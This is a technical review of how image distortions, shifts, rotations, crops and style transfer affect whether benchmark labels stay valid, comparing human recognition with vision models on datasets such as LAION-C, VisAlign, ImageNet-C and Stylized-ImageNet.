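The argument for leaving out images that people can't recognise is that their labels no longer apply. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out in *VisAlign*, a dataset that compares models' answers with people's, that a growing corruption eventually turns any picture into plain black or pure noise. A prediction is then based on noise instead of features of the class. The label must stop applying before then, but no general rule determines when, because visibility depends on the object, the corruption and the individual picture. Researchers therefore have to ask people whether they can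 still recognise the object.

The argument for marking the answer correct is that the label remains valid as long as the image determines the class. What people recognise depends partly on their screen. Brightening the dark file might make the elephant visible without adding any information, and it would be odd if turning up a monitor could make an invalid item valid. Lee and colleagues accept that a model might recognise more than people do, and that an experimenter could check this by having the model guess in a dark room and then turning on the light, but say that nobody can do this with a single stored photograph. That is true of most photographs, but the builder of a corruption benchmark can check the guess against the clean original.

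Under the remaining view, the right target is the spread of human answers, including "cannot tell". If 60 of 100 people see an elephant and 40 cannot tell, a single label leaves out the doubt, and deleting the picture discards the 60 correct answers. A model that matches the spread is about as confident as people are, which is useful where overconfidence is dangerous. However, this target penalises a model for recognising images better than people do.

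### LAION-C

ImageNet-C's blur, noise and compression are common on the web, so a model trained on web images may already have seen them. Li and colleagues therefore designed LAION-C around six distortions that hardly ever occur there:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the photograph with another picture of similar colour.
- Glitched slides regions sideways and shifts the colour channels apart.
- Vertical Lines redraws the photograph in short line segments.
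- Geometric Shapes covers it with plain shapes.
- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

They applied each distortion at five levels to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs in 16 broad classes, which gave 131,040 pictures. They wanted accuracy to fall from nearly perfect to chance, so they adjusted the strongest level of each distortion until either people or a reference model did no better than chance. Some of the pictures are therefore unrecognisable to people by design, but all of them keep their source labels.

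The 19 observers completed 11,400 trials, 600 each. Every observer saw two of the six distortions, so about six people saw each one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five levels. The best model is the best of 18 with published results for each distortion, none of which were trained on LAION-C's distortions. The last two columns give the results for the network the researchers fine-tuned to test whether the pictures were solvable.

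| Distortion | Average observer | Best observer | Best model | Network before fine-tuning | Network after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 |

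The best models beat the best observers by 18 points on Stickers, 35 on Luminance Checkerboard and 41 on Geometric Shapes. On the first three distortions in the table, the gap is under five points in either direction, which is too small to interpret. Each observer saw only 300 pictures per distortion, so the standard error is two to three points. At the strongest level of Vertical Lines, people did better than every model.

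People and models also failed on different pictures. Agreement between their errors was at most about 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each could therefore identify some pictures that the other could not, so a filter based on human recognition would also remove some pictures that models can identify.

Mosaic and Stickers raise a separate problem with labels. Each source photograph shows only one of the 16 classes, but these two distortions add pieces of other ImageNet photographs. In one published example, GPT-4o answered "butterfly" for a mosaic of a fruit and explained that many of the small pictures showed butterflies. The benchmark counts this as an error, which is correct if the question is about the large picture that the small ones form, but the answer does describe part of the distorted image.

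### What the solvability test proves

After fine-tuning, the network was right about these percentages of pictures at each level:

| Distortion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 96.3 | 93.0 | 88.7 | 69.6 | 47.7 |
| Glitched | 98.6 | 97.5 | 95.4 | 94.2 | 93.4 |
| Vertical Lines | 95.9 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 90.0 |
| Geometric Shapes | 99.4 | 98.6 | 93.6 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
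| Stickers | 98.8 | 96.5 | 63.7 | 31.8 | 14.3 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 92.5 |

Before fine-tuning, the same network scored 19.4% on level 5 of Vertical Lines and 14.7% on level 5 of Mosaic. The published figures for the other two covering distortions, Geometric Shapes and Stickers, are inconsistent. Their level-by-level results before fine-tuning average 12% and 45% respectively, but the summary gives 64.4% and 24.6%. After fine-tuning, the level-by-level averages and the summary figures differ by at most about six points.

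The network did not see the test photographs during fine-tuning, and guessing among 16 classes could not produce 90% accuracy. So nearly all the labels hold at every level under the information test, at least for Glitched, Vertical Lines and Luminance Checkerboard.

The low scores are less conclusive. At level 5 of Stickers, the network was right 14.3% of the time when guessing would give 6.25%, so it recognised roughly one picture in 12. Stickers cover about 92% of the object at that level, but the network scored 73.7% when geometric shapes covered 93%. Plain shapes are probably easier to tell apart from a photograph than scraps of other photographs are. Li and colleagues suspect that the top levels of Stickers and Mosaic may be too hard, but think more careful training could raise the scores.

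Some of the surviving information may be in the background. Li and colleagues say that at high levels of Stickers little or no meaningful information about the object remains, yet some models still succeed. They leave it to later work to determine which cues the models use. Researchers could test this by painting out the object in every photograph, applying the distortions, and training a second network on the result. If that network did about as well, the surviving information would be mostly in the background, and the pictures would test knowledge of where objects usually appear more than recognition of the objects.

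### Networks trained on one distortion

The same gap between people and trained networks appeared in the 2018 laboratory study by Geirhos and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions, including noise, blur, reduced contrast and phase noise, and tested it on new pictures with the distortion it had learned. These specialised networks beat people by a large margin every time. At the strengths the researchers compared, human errors therefore left a good deal of class information unused. (Some of that margin might disappear if people had more than a fifth of a second to look.)

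The networks' skill did not carry over to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people. Networks trained on eight distortions at once did well on all eight but scored only 11% to 14% on a kind of noise left out of their training. A network trained only on that noise scored above 70%.

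The specialist's result shows that at least 70% of the pictures could be classified correctly, so most of the general network's errors were due to the network and not the labels. Without that result, a reader might have concluded from the general network's score of 11% to 14% that the noise had destroyed the pictures.

People's failure to recognise an image is not enough reason to call the item invalid. If a trained network succeeds where people fail, the item can still test how well machines extract information from damaged images. But a model that gets it wrong hasn't fallen short of human vision, so the error shouldn't be called "subhuman". If both people and the network fail, neither result supports the label, and the benchmark's builder should have to show that the item can be answered.

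### Scoring against the spread of human answers

Lee and colleagues built their dataset around ten mammals that most people know, such as tigers, zebras and elephants. It includes 200 pictures that they either cropped or degraded with one of 15 corruptions. The corruptions follow ImageNet-C's method but have ten intensities instead of five. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk could name one of the ten animals or choose "None of the 10 mammals, uncertain, or unrecognizable". Each picture's label is the share of people who gave each of the 11 answers.

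The researchers collected 134 answers per picture to estimate these shares to within five percentage points. This margin assumes that the true share of an answer is one in 11. If half of people recognise the animal, the margin grows to nearly nine points, so the labels are least certain for pictures at the border between recognisable and unrecognisable. The answer options in the instructions printed in the appendix also differ, for no stated reason, from the dataset's classes. They list a hippo and a pig instead of a rhinoceros and a kangaroo. If workers saw the printed list, they could not have chosen "rhinoceros" or "kangaroo".

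To compare a model with people, Lee and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If p is the share of people who give an answer and q is the probability the model assigns to it, the standard formula is

distance = √(1 − Σ√(pq)),

where the sum runs over all 11 answers. Suppose 60% of people say "tiger" and 40% cannot tell.

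| Model's answer | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| 60% tiger, 40% cannot tell | 0 |
| 100% tiger | 0.47 |
| 100% cannot tell | 0.61 |
| 60% tiger, 40% zebra | 0.63 |

The second model may classify every such tiger correctly, but it scores worse than the model that reproduces human doubt. This scoring suits a test of whether a model's uncertainty matches people's, but it would be a poor measure of how much the model can recognise.

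Lee and colleagues say they chose this distance partly because it accounts for how a model spreads its wrong answers. The standard formula does this only when people disagree. If everyone says "tiger", only the model's probability for "tiger" affects the result, so a model that puts the remaining 70% on one wrong answer gets the same 0.67 as a model that splits it between two. This matters little for badly corrupted pictures, because people usually disagree about them.

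None of the models came close to matching the spread of human answers on the cropped and corrupted pictures. Among models trained only on the dataset's own clear photographs, the smallest distance from the human answers was 0.54. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet reduced it to 0.26, compared with 0.06 on unaltered photographs. These classifiers had no built-in way to answer "cannot tell", so the researchers calculated a probability for that answer from other quantities, such as how evenly a model distributed probability over the ten animals. The distances therefore depend on that calculation as well as on what the model could recognise.

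A second score in *VisAlign* uses both human recognition and the original label. If more than half of the people name the animal, the model earns a point for naming it too. Otherwise, the model earns a point for abstaining, scores zero for naming the original animal, and incurs a penalty for naming any other animal. The score therefore doesn't penalise a model for recognising an animal that most people can't, but abstaining would earn more.

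### Letting a model say that it cannot tell

Abstention is easier to test in vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, because the question can allow it. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, asked models such as GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5 to sort 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ImageNet-C corruptions into ten broad categories. Accuracy fell as the noise grew. When told to answer "unknown" if a picture was ambiguous, the models rejected more pictures at higher noise levels and were much more accurate on the rest.

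Accuracy on the remaining pictures does not show whether the models rejected the right ones, because a model could score well by answering only the easiest few and rejecting hundreds that people would recognise. To compare rejection with human doubt, Wang and Nalisnick used 5,000 pictures from Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classify galaxies by shape. The models were less accurate on galaxies that the volunteers disagreed about, but letting the models reject pictures barely helped. The researchers think the models had learned too little about galaxies to identify the ambiguous ones, so the result may not apply to everyday objects.

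A model without explicit permission to abstain may keep guessing. In an example from *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), Claude correctly located a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto up to the third level of blur. At the fourth level it answered "Lake Como in Italy", and its stated confidence rose from 70% to 75%. At the fifth it answered only "Lake". Some newer tests state the rule for abstaining in advance. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a benchmark of questions about a robot's surroundings, tells models to abstain when the crucial evidence is blurred, hidden or cropped out.

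The wording of the option to abstain makes a large difference to how often models choose it. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) added simulated fog to 1,000 everyday scenes and asked five small models to identify an object inside a red box, with four choices. They measured the fog by visibility, the distance at which a black object almost disappears. At a visibility of 7.8 metres, four of the models chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" for 85% to 97% of the pictures. When the option read "I don't know", one of these four chose it for 53% of the pictures, down from 85%. The fifth model chose the longer option for 96% of the clear pictures too, so its abstentions carried no information about visibility.

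The four models almost stopped abstaining when asked whether the object belonged to a named category. They abstained on at most 10% of these questions at the same visibility, and they answered "no" nearly every time when the picture was blank. A "no" may mean "I see something else" or "I see nothing", and only the second is reasonable for a blank picture.

In fog this thick, "cannot tell" is often the right answer under any of the three standards. An object 14 metres away keeps about 0.1% of its contrast at a visibility of 7.8 metres, according to the formula Fauzan and Surya used. That is less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file, so rounding removes nearly all of it, and neither a person nor a specially trained network could recover it.

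ImageNet-C's fog is much milder by the same measure. When matched by remaining contrast, its five levels correspond to typical visibilities from 110 metres down to 55 metres. At level 5, the models still identified 85% to 97% of the objects. The box and the four choices made the task far easier than choosing among 1,000 classes, but the result suggests that the strongest fog in ImageNet-C usually leaves the broad category intact.

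## Shifts, rotations and crops

A shift, rotation or crop can make an image's label wrong by pushing the object out of the frame or turning a 6 into a 9. Unlike fog or noise, it leaves whatever remains in the frame as clear as before. Many tests of these transformations check only whether a model's answer stays the same, not whether the original label still applies.

### Consistent answers and correct answers

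A stability test gives a model two versions of a picture and compares its two predictions, so it needs no source label. Hendrycks and Dietterich built one, ImageNet-P, alongside ImageNet-C. They made sequences of more than 30 frames from each validation photograph. Most of these sequences change the photograph slightly at each step. In one kind, the photograph slides from right to left, one pixel per frame. In others, it turns, tilts or changes size.

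Their score for these sequences, the flip probability, is the share of neighbouring frames between which the model's answer changes. For m sequences of n frames each,

flip probability = number of changes / (m × (n − 1)).

Suppose a photograph of a goldfinch slides across five frames, which gives four pairs of neighbours.

| Model | Answers | Flip probability | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
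| A | goldfinch, goldfinch, brambling, goldfinch, goldfinch | 2/4 = 50% | 80% |
| B | house finch in all five frames | 0% | 0% |

Model B's predictions are perfectly consistent and always wrong. AlexNet's flip probability was 11.0% for translation, 13.1% for rotation and 23.5% for scaling. The corresponding figures for ResNet-50, calculated from published results, are about 4.8%, 6.8% and 11.3%.

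Vision-language models also give consistent wrong answers. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about photographs and slightly altered versions of them. The model never changed its answer on 71% of the questions, and 88% of those stable answers were right, so it was consistently wrong on about one question in 12. On the remaining questions, its accuracy on the original pictures was about 56%. Stability is therefore a useful sign that an answer is correct, but it is far from proof.

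Accuracy can also stay the same while many answers change, if as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The fall in accuracy between two versions therefore cannot exceed the share of changed answers, and it may be much smaller.

A stability test still assumes that both versions of an image have the same right answer. If a photograph shows a desk and a computer mouse, a model that switches between the two counts as unstable even though both answers are correct. After 30 one-pixel shifts, a picture 224 pixels wide has lost a strip 30 pixels wide, and if the object was in that strip, the model should change its answer.

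### One-pixel shifts

For a single pixel this assumption is safe, and the early results were striking. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, on 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They made pairs of pictures in four ways:

- They cut a random square out of the photograph, then moved the square diagonally by one pixel.
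- They shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background, then moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same but filled the background with a blend of nearby colours.
- They left the small photograph in place on the black background and enlarged it by one pixel.

The predictions of one version of ResNet-50 changed for 14% of the pairs made by the first method and 29% of those made by the second. For another published version, the figures were 6% and 20%. Azulay and Weiss looked through pairs of pictures, saw no difference between the two pictures in a pair, and found the objects equally recognisable in both. Wrong or doubtful labels cannot explain these changes, because the test does not use labels and both pictures show the same thing.

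The explanation is subsampling, in which a network keeps only some positions in its internal maps to save computation. Suppose a beak detector outputs 1 where it finds a beak and 0 elsewhere. Its output along a row of seven positions might be 0 0 0 1 0 0 0. A layer that keeps every second value, starting with the first, passes on 0 0 0 0, so the detection is lost. If the bird moves one pixel to the left, the detector outputs 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 and the layer passes on 0 1 0 0, which keeps the detection.

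Blurring the row before subsampling helps because it spreads the response over several positions. With one common blur, the layer outputs 0 4 4 0 in the first case and 1 6 1 0 in the second, and both rows add up to 8. But networks contain nonlinear steps, which can undo the benefit. If the next step sets every value below 5 to zero, the first row becomes all zeros while the second still contains a 6. When Azulay and Weiss tested networks with such blurring built in, shifting a small embedded photograph by one pixel still changed the answer about 15% of the time.

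Training on randomly placed crops teaches a network to ignore small shifts mainly in pictures that resemble the training set. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle at a certain size. When photographs of this typical kind were shifted slightly, the networks almost never changed their answers, but for the least typical photographs they did so nearly 30% of the time.

### Larger shifts and rotations

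In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested easily noticeable changes. They rotated ImageNet photographs by up to 30 degrees, shifted them by up to 24 pixels in each direction (a little under 10% of their width), and filled the gaps with black. They measured a ResNet-50's accuracy on one random change per photograph, and also under a search that tried up to 775 combinations of rotation and shift and counted the photograph as a failure if the network misclassified it under any of them.

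| Change | Accuracy, random change | Accuracy, worst change found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | – |
| Shift | 73.2% | 60.4% |
| Rotation | 67.9% | 45.0% |
| Both | 63.4% | 31.4% |

These changes also remove part of the picture. Rotating a square image by 30 degrees inside a frame of the same size cuts off the corners, about 15% of the area. Shifting it 24 pixels both horizontally and vertically removes about as much. Some objects near the edge must disappear, so part of the drop in accuracy could come from images that no longer show the labeled object.

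Two of the researchers' checks suggest that missing content explains little of the lost accuracy. In the first, they placed the photographs on a black canvas large enough to keep everything in view. A network trained on these padded pictures lost even more accuracy under random changes, falling from 73.6% to 46.6%. In the second, they trained a network on the hardest of ten random changes to each training photograph. It scored 76.1% on unaltered pictures and 73.2% on randomly changed ones. This training therefore recovered most of the 12.6 points that the ordinary network lost, and missing content probably accounts for no more than about three.

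The worst-case figures need a stricter check of the labels. If 774 versions of a photograph keep their label and one cuts the object out of the frame, a random test will rarely use that version, but an exhaustive search will find it. If the model then correctly does not recognize the object, the whole photograph counts as an error. Engstrom and colleagues did not report how often this happened.

### What fills the gap at the border

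When a picture moves, something has to fill the space it leaves behind, and the choice can affect the label.

Black borders add no new object to a picture, but they make it look unusual, and networks are sensitive to this. When Engstrom and colleagues trained networks with black borders and tested them with mirrored ones, or the reverse, accuracy dropped significantly. Mirrored borders can create a second copy of an object near the edge, which matters little for "Is this a dog?" but changes the right answer to "How many dogs are there?"

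A cyclic shift moves pixels pushed off one side of an image to the opposite side. No pixels are lost, but the shift may split an object at the edge into two parts on opposite sides.

The most natural way to shift an image is to cut a slightly different window from a larger photograph, as if the camera had moved. This brings in real scenery, which may include a new object. Even with a one-pixel shift, the two windows differ by a strip of real content along the border. Azulay and Weiss acknowledge this drawback of their crop method, so they also used embedded pictures that keep everything in view.

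### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Most newer models use vision transformers, which typically cut a picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and attach a code for each patch's position. A one-pixel shift moves a column of pixels from each patch into its neighbour, so every patch changes. A shift of 16 pixels keeps the patches intact but gives them different position codes.

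Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, measured how shifts affect XCiT, a 2021 vision transformer. After a random cyclic shift, the small version's prediction stayed the same on 91.4% of ImageNet validation images, and the nano version's on 83.7%. When the researchers tried every shift of up to six pixels and kept the worst result, the small version's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9%.

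They then rebuilt the network so that its internal steps respect shifts. The new version gave the same answer after a shift on 99.5% of images, with nearly the same accuracy as before (81.8%). Nearly all of the original network's changed answers therefore came from its design rather than from anything the shift did to the pictures. Training the new version took 487 hours, compared with 69 for the original.

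Vision-language models also change their answers when a picture is shifted. Rosenfeld and colleagues applied eight cyclic shifts of up to 16 pixels to each picture and asked two commercial models the same question each time. GPT-4o changed its answer at least once on 19% of the pictures, and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 17%. Across all the shifted pictures, 8% of GPT-4o's answers differed from its original answer. If those changes had been spread at random, they would have affected about half the pictures, so they were concentrated in a minority of them. Both models have since had several successors, which may be steadier.

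A shift this small almost always preserves the right answer, but the type of question matters. Cyclic shifts changed at least one of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers on 31% of counting questions and 14% of questions about the whole scene. Wraparound could reasonably confuse a count, for example when a person at the left edge has an arm that reappears on the right. But it can't be the main cause of the changes, because adding a black border or trimming the edges wraps nothing around and still affected 30% of the counting questions.

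Large rotations remain harder than shifts for at least one widely used vision transformer, DINOv2. *What DINO saw* (2026) reports how well the model labels the regions of a photograph. Its score, which measures overlap with the correct regions, was 0.762 on ordinary pictures, 0.760 after a cyclic shift and 0.456 after a quarter turn. The researchers turned the model's internal map back before scoring it, so the correct regions still lined up. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) explains that position codes are part of the difficulty because they stop a transformer from treating all orientations alike.

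### When orientation carries meaning

People also find some objects harder to recognise when they are sideways or upside down, so human data are needed to tell whether a quarter turn preserves the label. In their 2018 laboratory study, Geirhos and colleagues showed people greyscale photographs turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Each person saw 320 photographs per angle, for the usual fifth of a second apiece, and chose from the usual 16 icons. People outperformed the study's three networks by a larger margin on rotated photographs than on those with reduced contrast or phase noise. But a specially trained network beat people on rotated photographs, so the images still contained the information needed to recognise the objects.

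That experiment concerns objects whose names don't depend on their orientation. An upside-down chair is still a chair, and the same holds for nearly everything in ImageNet.

Engstrom and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with shifts and rotations of up to 30 degrees. It scored 99.4% on randomly transformed digits and 99.5% on unaltered ones, so the labels hold well over that range. At 180 degrees, however, a 6 becomes a 9. The image is still sharp and a viewer will recognise a digit at once, but the source label is now wrong, and a network that still answers "6" has learned to reproduce the labelling error. The same rotation also reverses the direction of an arrow.

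Printed text is an intermediate case because a tilted word is still the same word but is harder to read. Rotating images by 30 degrees in either direction changed at least one of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers on 26% of document questions, compared with 14% of questions in a more general set. A person could tilt their head and read the document, so most of these changes are probably real failures.

Whether a rotation preserves the answer can also depend on the question. Rotating a picture doesn't change the answer to "Is there an elephant in the room?", but it can change the answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?" Rosenfeld and colleagues had a language model sort questions into these two groups, and rotated the pictures through a full circle in 30-degree steps. Answers changed much more often when the question depended on orientation, as they should. Many answers to the other questions also changed,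 and only those changes are clear evidence of instability. A score that pools the two groups penalises models for some correct answers.

*RotBench* (2025) tests whether multimodal models can identify how far a photograph has been rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees), so rotating the image changes the correct answer. A model that gave the same answer at every angle would get a perfect score on a stability test but 25% on *RotBench*.

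### Crops that lose the labelled object

Cropping can remove the labelled object from a picture, which is easy to overlook because cropping is so common in training. The standard method is to cut out a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the photograph's area, enlarge it to full size and keep the source label. In *Re-labeling ImageNet*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) drew 100 such crops from each of the 50,000 validation images and compared them with boxes drawn around the labelled objects. In 8% of the crops, no part of the box was visible. Cropping a benchmark's test pictures this way and copying the labels would therefore make roughly 8% of its items invalid from the start.

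They also report that only 23.5% of crops had an overlap above 50%. The overlap is the area shared by the crop and the box, divided by the total area the two cover. If an ox fills the whole photograph and the crop shows a quarter of it, the overlap is 25%, although every pixel in the crop belongs to the ox. Low overlap can therefore mean that the object is missing, cut off, or larger than the crop, so the figure is weaker evidence about labels than it seems.

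Training on mislabelled crops measurably lowers accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained with the source labels reached 77.5% accuracy. Using one label per crop from a stronger model raised accuracy to 78.4%. Using one label per whole photograph from the same stronger model left it at 77.5%, so the gain came from matching the label to the crop.

Yun and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph that has the source label "ox" but also shows a barn and a fence. Suppose a similar photograph, 400 pixels wide and 300 high, is to be cropped. The ox occupies a 160-by-140-pixel box at the lower right, starting 220 pixels from the left edge and 140 from the top. The barn fills a 180-by-140-pixel box at the upper left.

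A crop of the upper-left 200 by 200 pixels covers a third of the photograph. It contains none of the ox and the whole barn, and the barn's bounding box fills 63% of the crop, so the correct label is now "barn". A benchmark that keeps the label "ox" marks the correct answer wrong and rewards a model that guesses "ox" from the farmyard. A stability test counts a model as inconsistent if it answers "ox" for the photograph and "barn" for the crop, even though both answers are correct.

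As with blurred multi-label images, a list of accepted classes taken from the full photograph would still include "ox", so the list has to come from the crop.

If the crop moves 40 pixels to the right, it includes a strip of the ox's box 20 pixels wide and 60 high, about 5% of the box. That might be enough to identify the animal if the strip shows the tip of a horn, but not if it shows a patch of brown flank. The strip might even show only grass, since a box also contains background.

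Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) studied such borderline fragments in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*. They showed people small pieces of photographs and kept trimming them or lowering their resolution until most viewers could no longer name the object. In this way they found minimal recognisable images, which people can still identify but which become unrecognisable after any further small reduction. Human recognition drops sharply at this point, and two fragments that look almost the same can have very different recognition rates.

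No fixed percentage of overlap can therefore guarantee that a tight crop keeps its label. Most ordinary crops are safer because they contain many clues to the object, so losing one matters little. For fragments near the limit of human recognition, a stability test needs human answers to both versions, because a model that names the object in only one may be responding as people do.

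## Stylised images, renditions and conflicting cues

Restyling keeps the whole object in the frame but changes its surface. A cat redrawn with the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant is still sharp and complete, but its correct label depends on whether "cat" refers to an outline or to a surface. The correct label can be similarly uncertain for renditions, which are drawings, toys, sculptures and other artificial depictions of an object.

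### How style transfer works

Style transfer combines the content of one image with the texture of another. It relies on a network that already classifies photographs. Each of the network's many channels records how strongly one pattern, such as a wrinkle or a patch of grey, appears at each position in the picture. To make the cat with elephant skin, the original, slow method goes through four steps:

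1. Run the cat photograph through the network and store the channels' values at every position. These values represent the content.
2. Run a photograph of elephant skin through the network. For each pair of channels, multiply their values at each position and add up the products. The resulting table, called a Gram matrix, represents the texture.
3. Run a trial picture through the network and measure how far its values are from the stored content, and its Gram matrix from the stored texture.
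4. Adjust the trial picture's pixels slightly to reduce a weighted sum of these two differences, and repeat many times.

The Gram matrix captures which patterns occur together, but not where they occur. If a wrinkle channel and a grey channel both have the values 1, 0, 1, 0 at four positions, the entry for the pair is 2, and it is still 2 if both have the values 0, 0, 1, 1. The optimiser can therefore spread elephant-skin texture over both the cat and the background.

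A faster method, AdaIN, skips the repeated adjustment. It shifts and rescales each channel's values so that their mean and standard deviation match those of the style picture, and a second network turns the result back into an image. If a channel has values of 1 and 3 at two positions in the cat photograph, and the same channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in the style picture, the new values are 6 and 14. The second position still has the stronger response, which helps to preserve the outline.

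### Stylized-ImageNet

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) created Stylized-ImageNet by using AdaIN to restyle each ImageNet training and validation image once, with a random painting from a collection of 79,434, and keeping the source labels. Brushwork seldom suggests another ImageNet class, so the restyling mostly weakens the evidence for the source label without adding evidence for another class.

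The researchers did not test people on these pictures, but their training results are relevant to the information test. They report top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the label is among a model's five best guesses. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet scored 16.4% on the restyled pictures, while one trained on restyled pictures scored 79.0%. Most pictures therefore keep enough information to narrow the class down to five candidates. The same architecture reaches 92.9% on ordinary photographs, and some of the gap may come from pictures in which the restyling hid the markings that distinguish one terrier breed from another.

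The researchers also trained a network that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. It scored 70.0% on ordinary photographs but 10.0% on restyled ones, so small patches no longer identify the class in the restyled images.

### The cue-conflict pictures

For their best-known experiment, Geirhos and colleagues made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. They collected 160 pictures of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of the 16 everyday categories from their earlier experiments, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. Animal textures were patches of skin or fur, and textures for man-made objects were groups of the same object, such as many bottles side by side. They replaced any source picture that at least one of their four test networks misclassified.

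They then used the slow method to make five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 16 × 16 × 5 = 1,280 images. In 80 of these, the shape and texture come from the same category, which leaves 1,200 with conflicting cues.

Ten people each saw all 1,280 pictures in a 47-minute session. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds according to the main text, or 200 according to the appendix, followed by a mask and then the usual 16 icons. Participants were instructed to click on the category they saw and to guess if unsure, and were told that "there is no right or wrong answer". When people chose one of the picture's two categories, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure for the four networks ranged from 17% to 43%, with ResNet-50 at 22%. Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's figure to 81%.

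### What the shape-bias score leaves out

This percentage is called shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Answers that match neither cue drop out of the formula. The table shows four imaginary models tested on the 1,200 conflicting pictures.

| Model | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 960 | 240 | 0 | 80% |
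| B | 96 | 24 | 1,080 | 80% |
| C | 400 | 600 | 200 | 40% |
| D | 300 | 100 | 800 | 75% |

Models A and B have the same shape bias, although A recognises one of the cues in every picture and B in only one picture out of ten. If a new training method turned model C into model D, the model's shape bias would nearly double even though it recognised fewer shapes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) raises both objections to shape bias as a measure.

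Shape bias leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, and these are common. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks had to choose from the benchmark's categories, they matched the shape on about 20% of the pictures and the texture on 30%, so half of their answers matched neither. When they could choose from all of ImageNet's classes, the figures were 4% and 21%. Shape bias calculated from these averages falls from 40% to 16% only because the list of permitted answers is longer.

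Geirhos and colleagues noted that many of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a keyboard with elephant texture, the keyboard is no longer recognisable. That picture can hardly test a preference between shape and texture, because only one of the two cues is visible.

### Cat or elephant?

The main argument for labelling the cat with elephant skin "cat" is that people label it that way. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more groups of ten people. Those told to ignore the texture gave almost the same answers as people given neutral instructions, and those told to ignore the shape and click on the texture still often chose the shape. The preference for shape therefore doesn't come only from how people interpreted a vague question, and the label under the recognition test is "cat".

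Shape labels are also useful in training. A ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and restyled pictures had a mean corruption error (lower is better) of 69.3 on ImageNet-C, compared with 76.7 for one trained only on ordinary pictures. Shape labels can be useful for training even if they aren't the only correct labels.

However, a cue-conflict image contains evidence for both classes, and there is no real animal behind it to determine the correct label. It is reasonable to ask either whose outline the image shows or whose skin it shows, and the two questions have different right answers. The texture can also include whole objects. If a cat's outline is filled with bottles, "bottle" describes something in the picture, much as "butterfly" described the small pictures in LAION-C's mosaic of a fruit.

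Shape does not define every class. Kim and colleagues give the example of honeycomb, an ImageNet class that people can recognise from small patches of its pattern. In satellite photographs, a class such as "field" may have no typical outline.

If a benchmark using the 16 everyday categories must give one label to an image with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture, "cat" is the better choice. But a benchmark that accepts only the shape would count "elephant" and "boat" as the same error, although "elephant" matches the texture and "boat" matches nothing in the image. Shape bias avoids this problem by measuring how often answers match the shape rather than the texture, but it ignores answers like "boat" that match neither.

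### Removing one cue at a time

A model's preference between conflicting cues does not necessarily show what it relies on in ordinary photographs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, and also criticise the pictures. The "texture" includes colours and bits of outline, and it fills the background, so it covers much more of the picture than the object does. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

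*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) provides evidence for the objection about backgrounds. In its experiments, masking out the background texture in cue-conflict pictures raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised pictures raised it on the standard test, so a network's shape bias can rise substantially without any change in the network.

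Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in 800 ImageNet photographs, rather than setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into tiles and shuffled the tiles to disturb shape, smoothed surfaces while keeping strong edges to weaken texture, and removed colour. Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose a written category name or a "not clear" button. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy on unaltered photographs.

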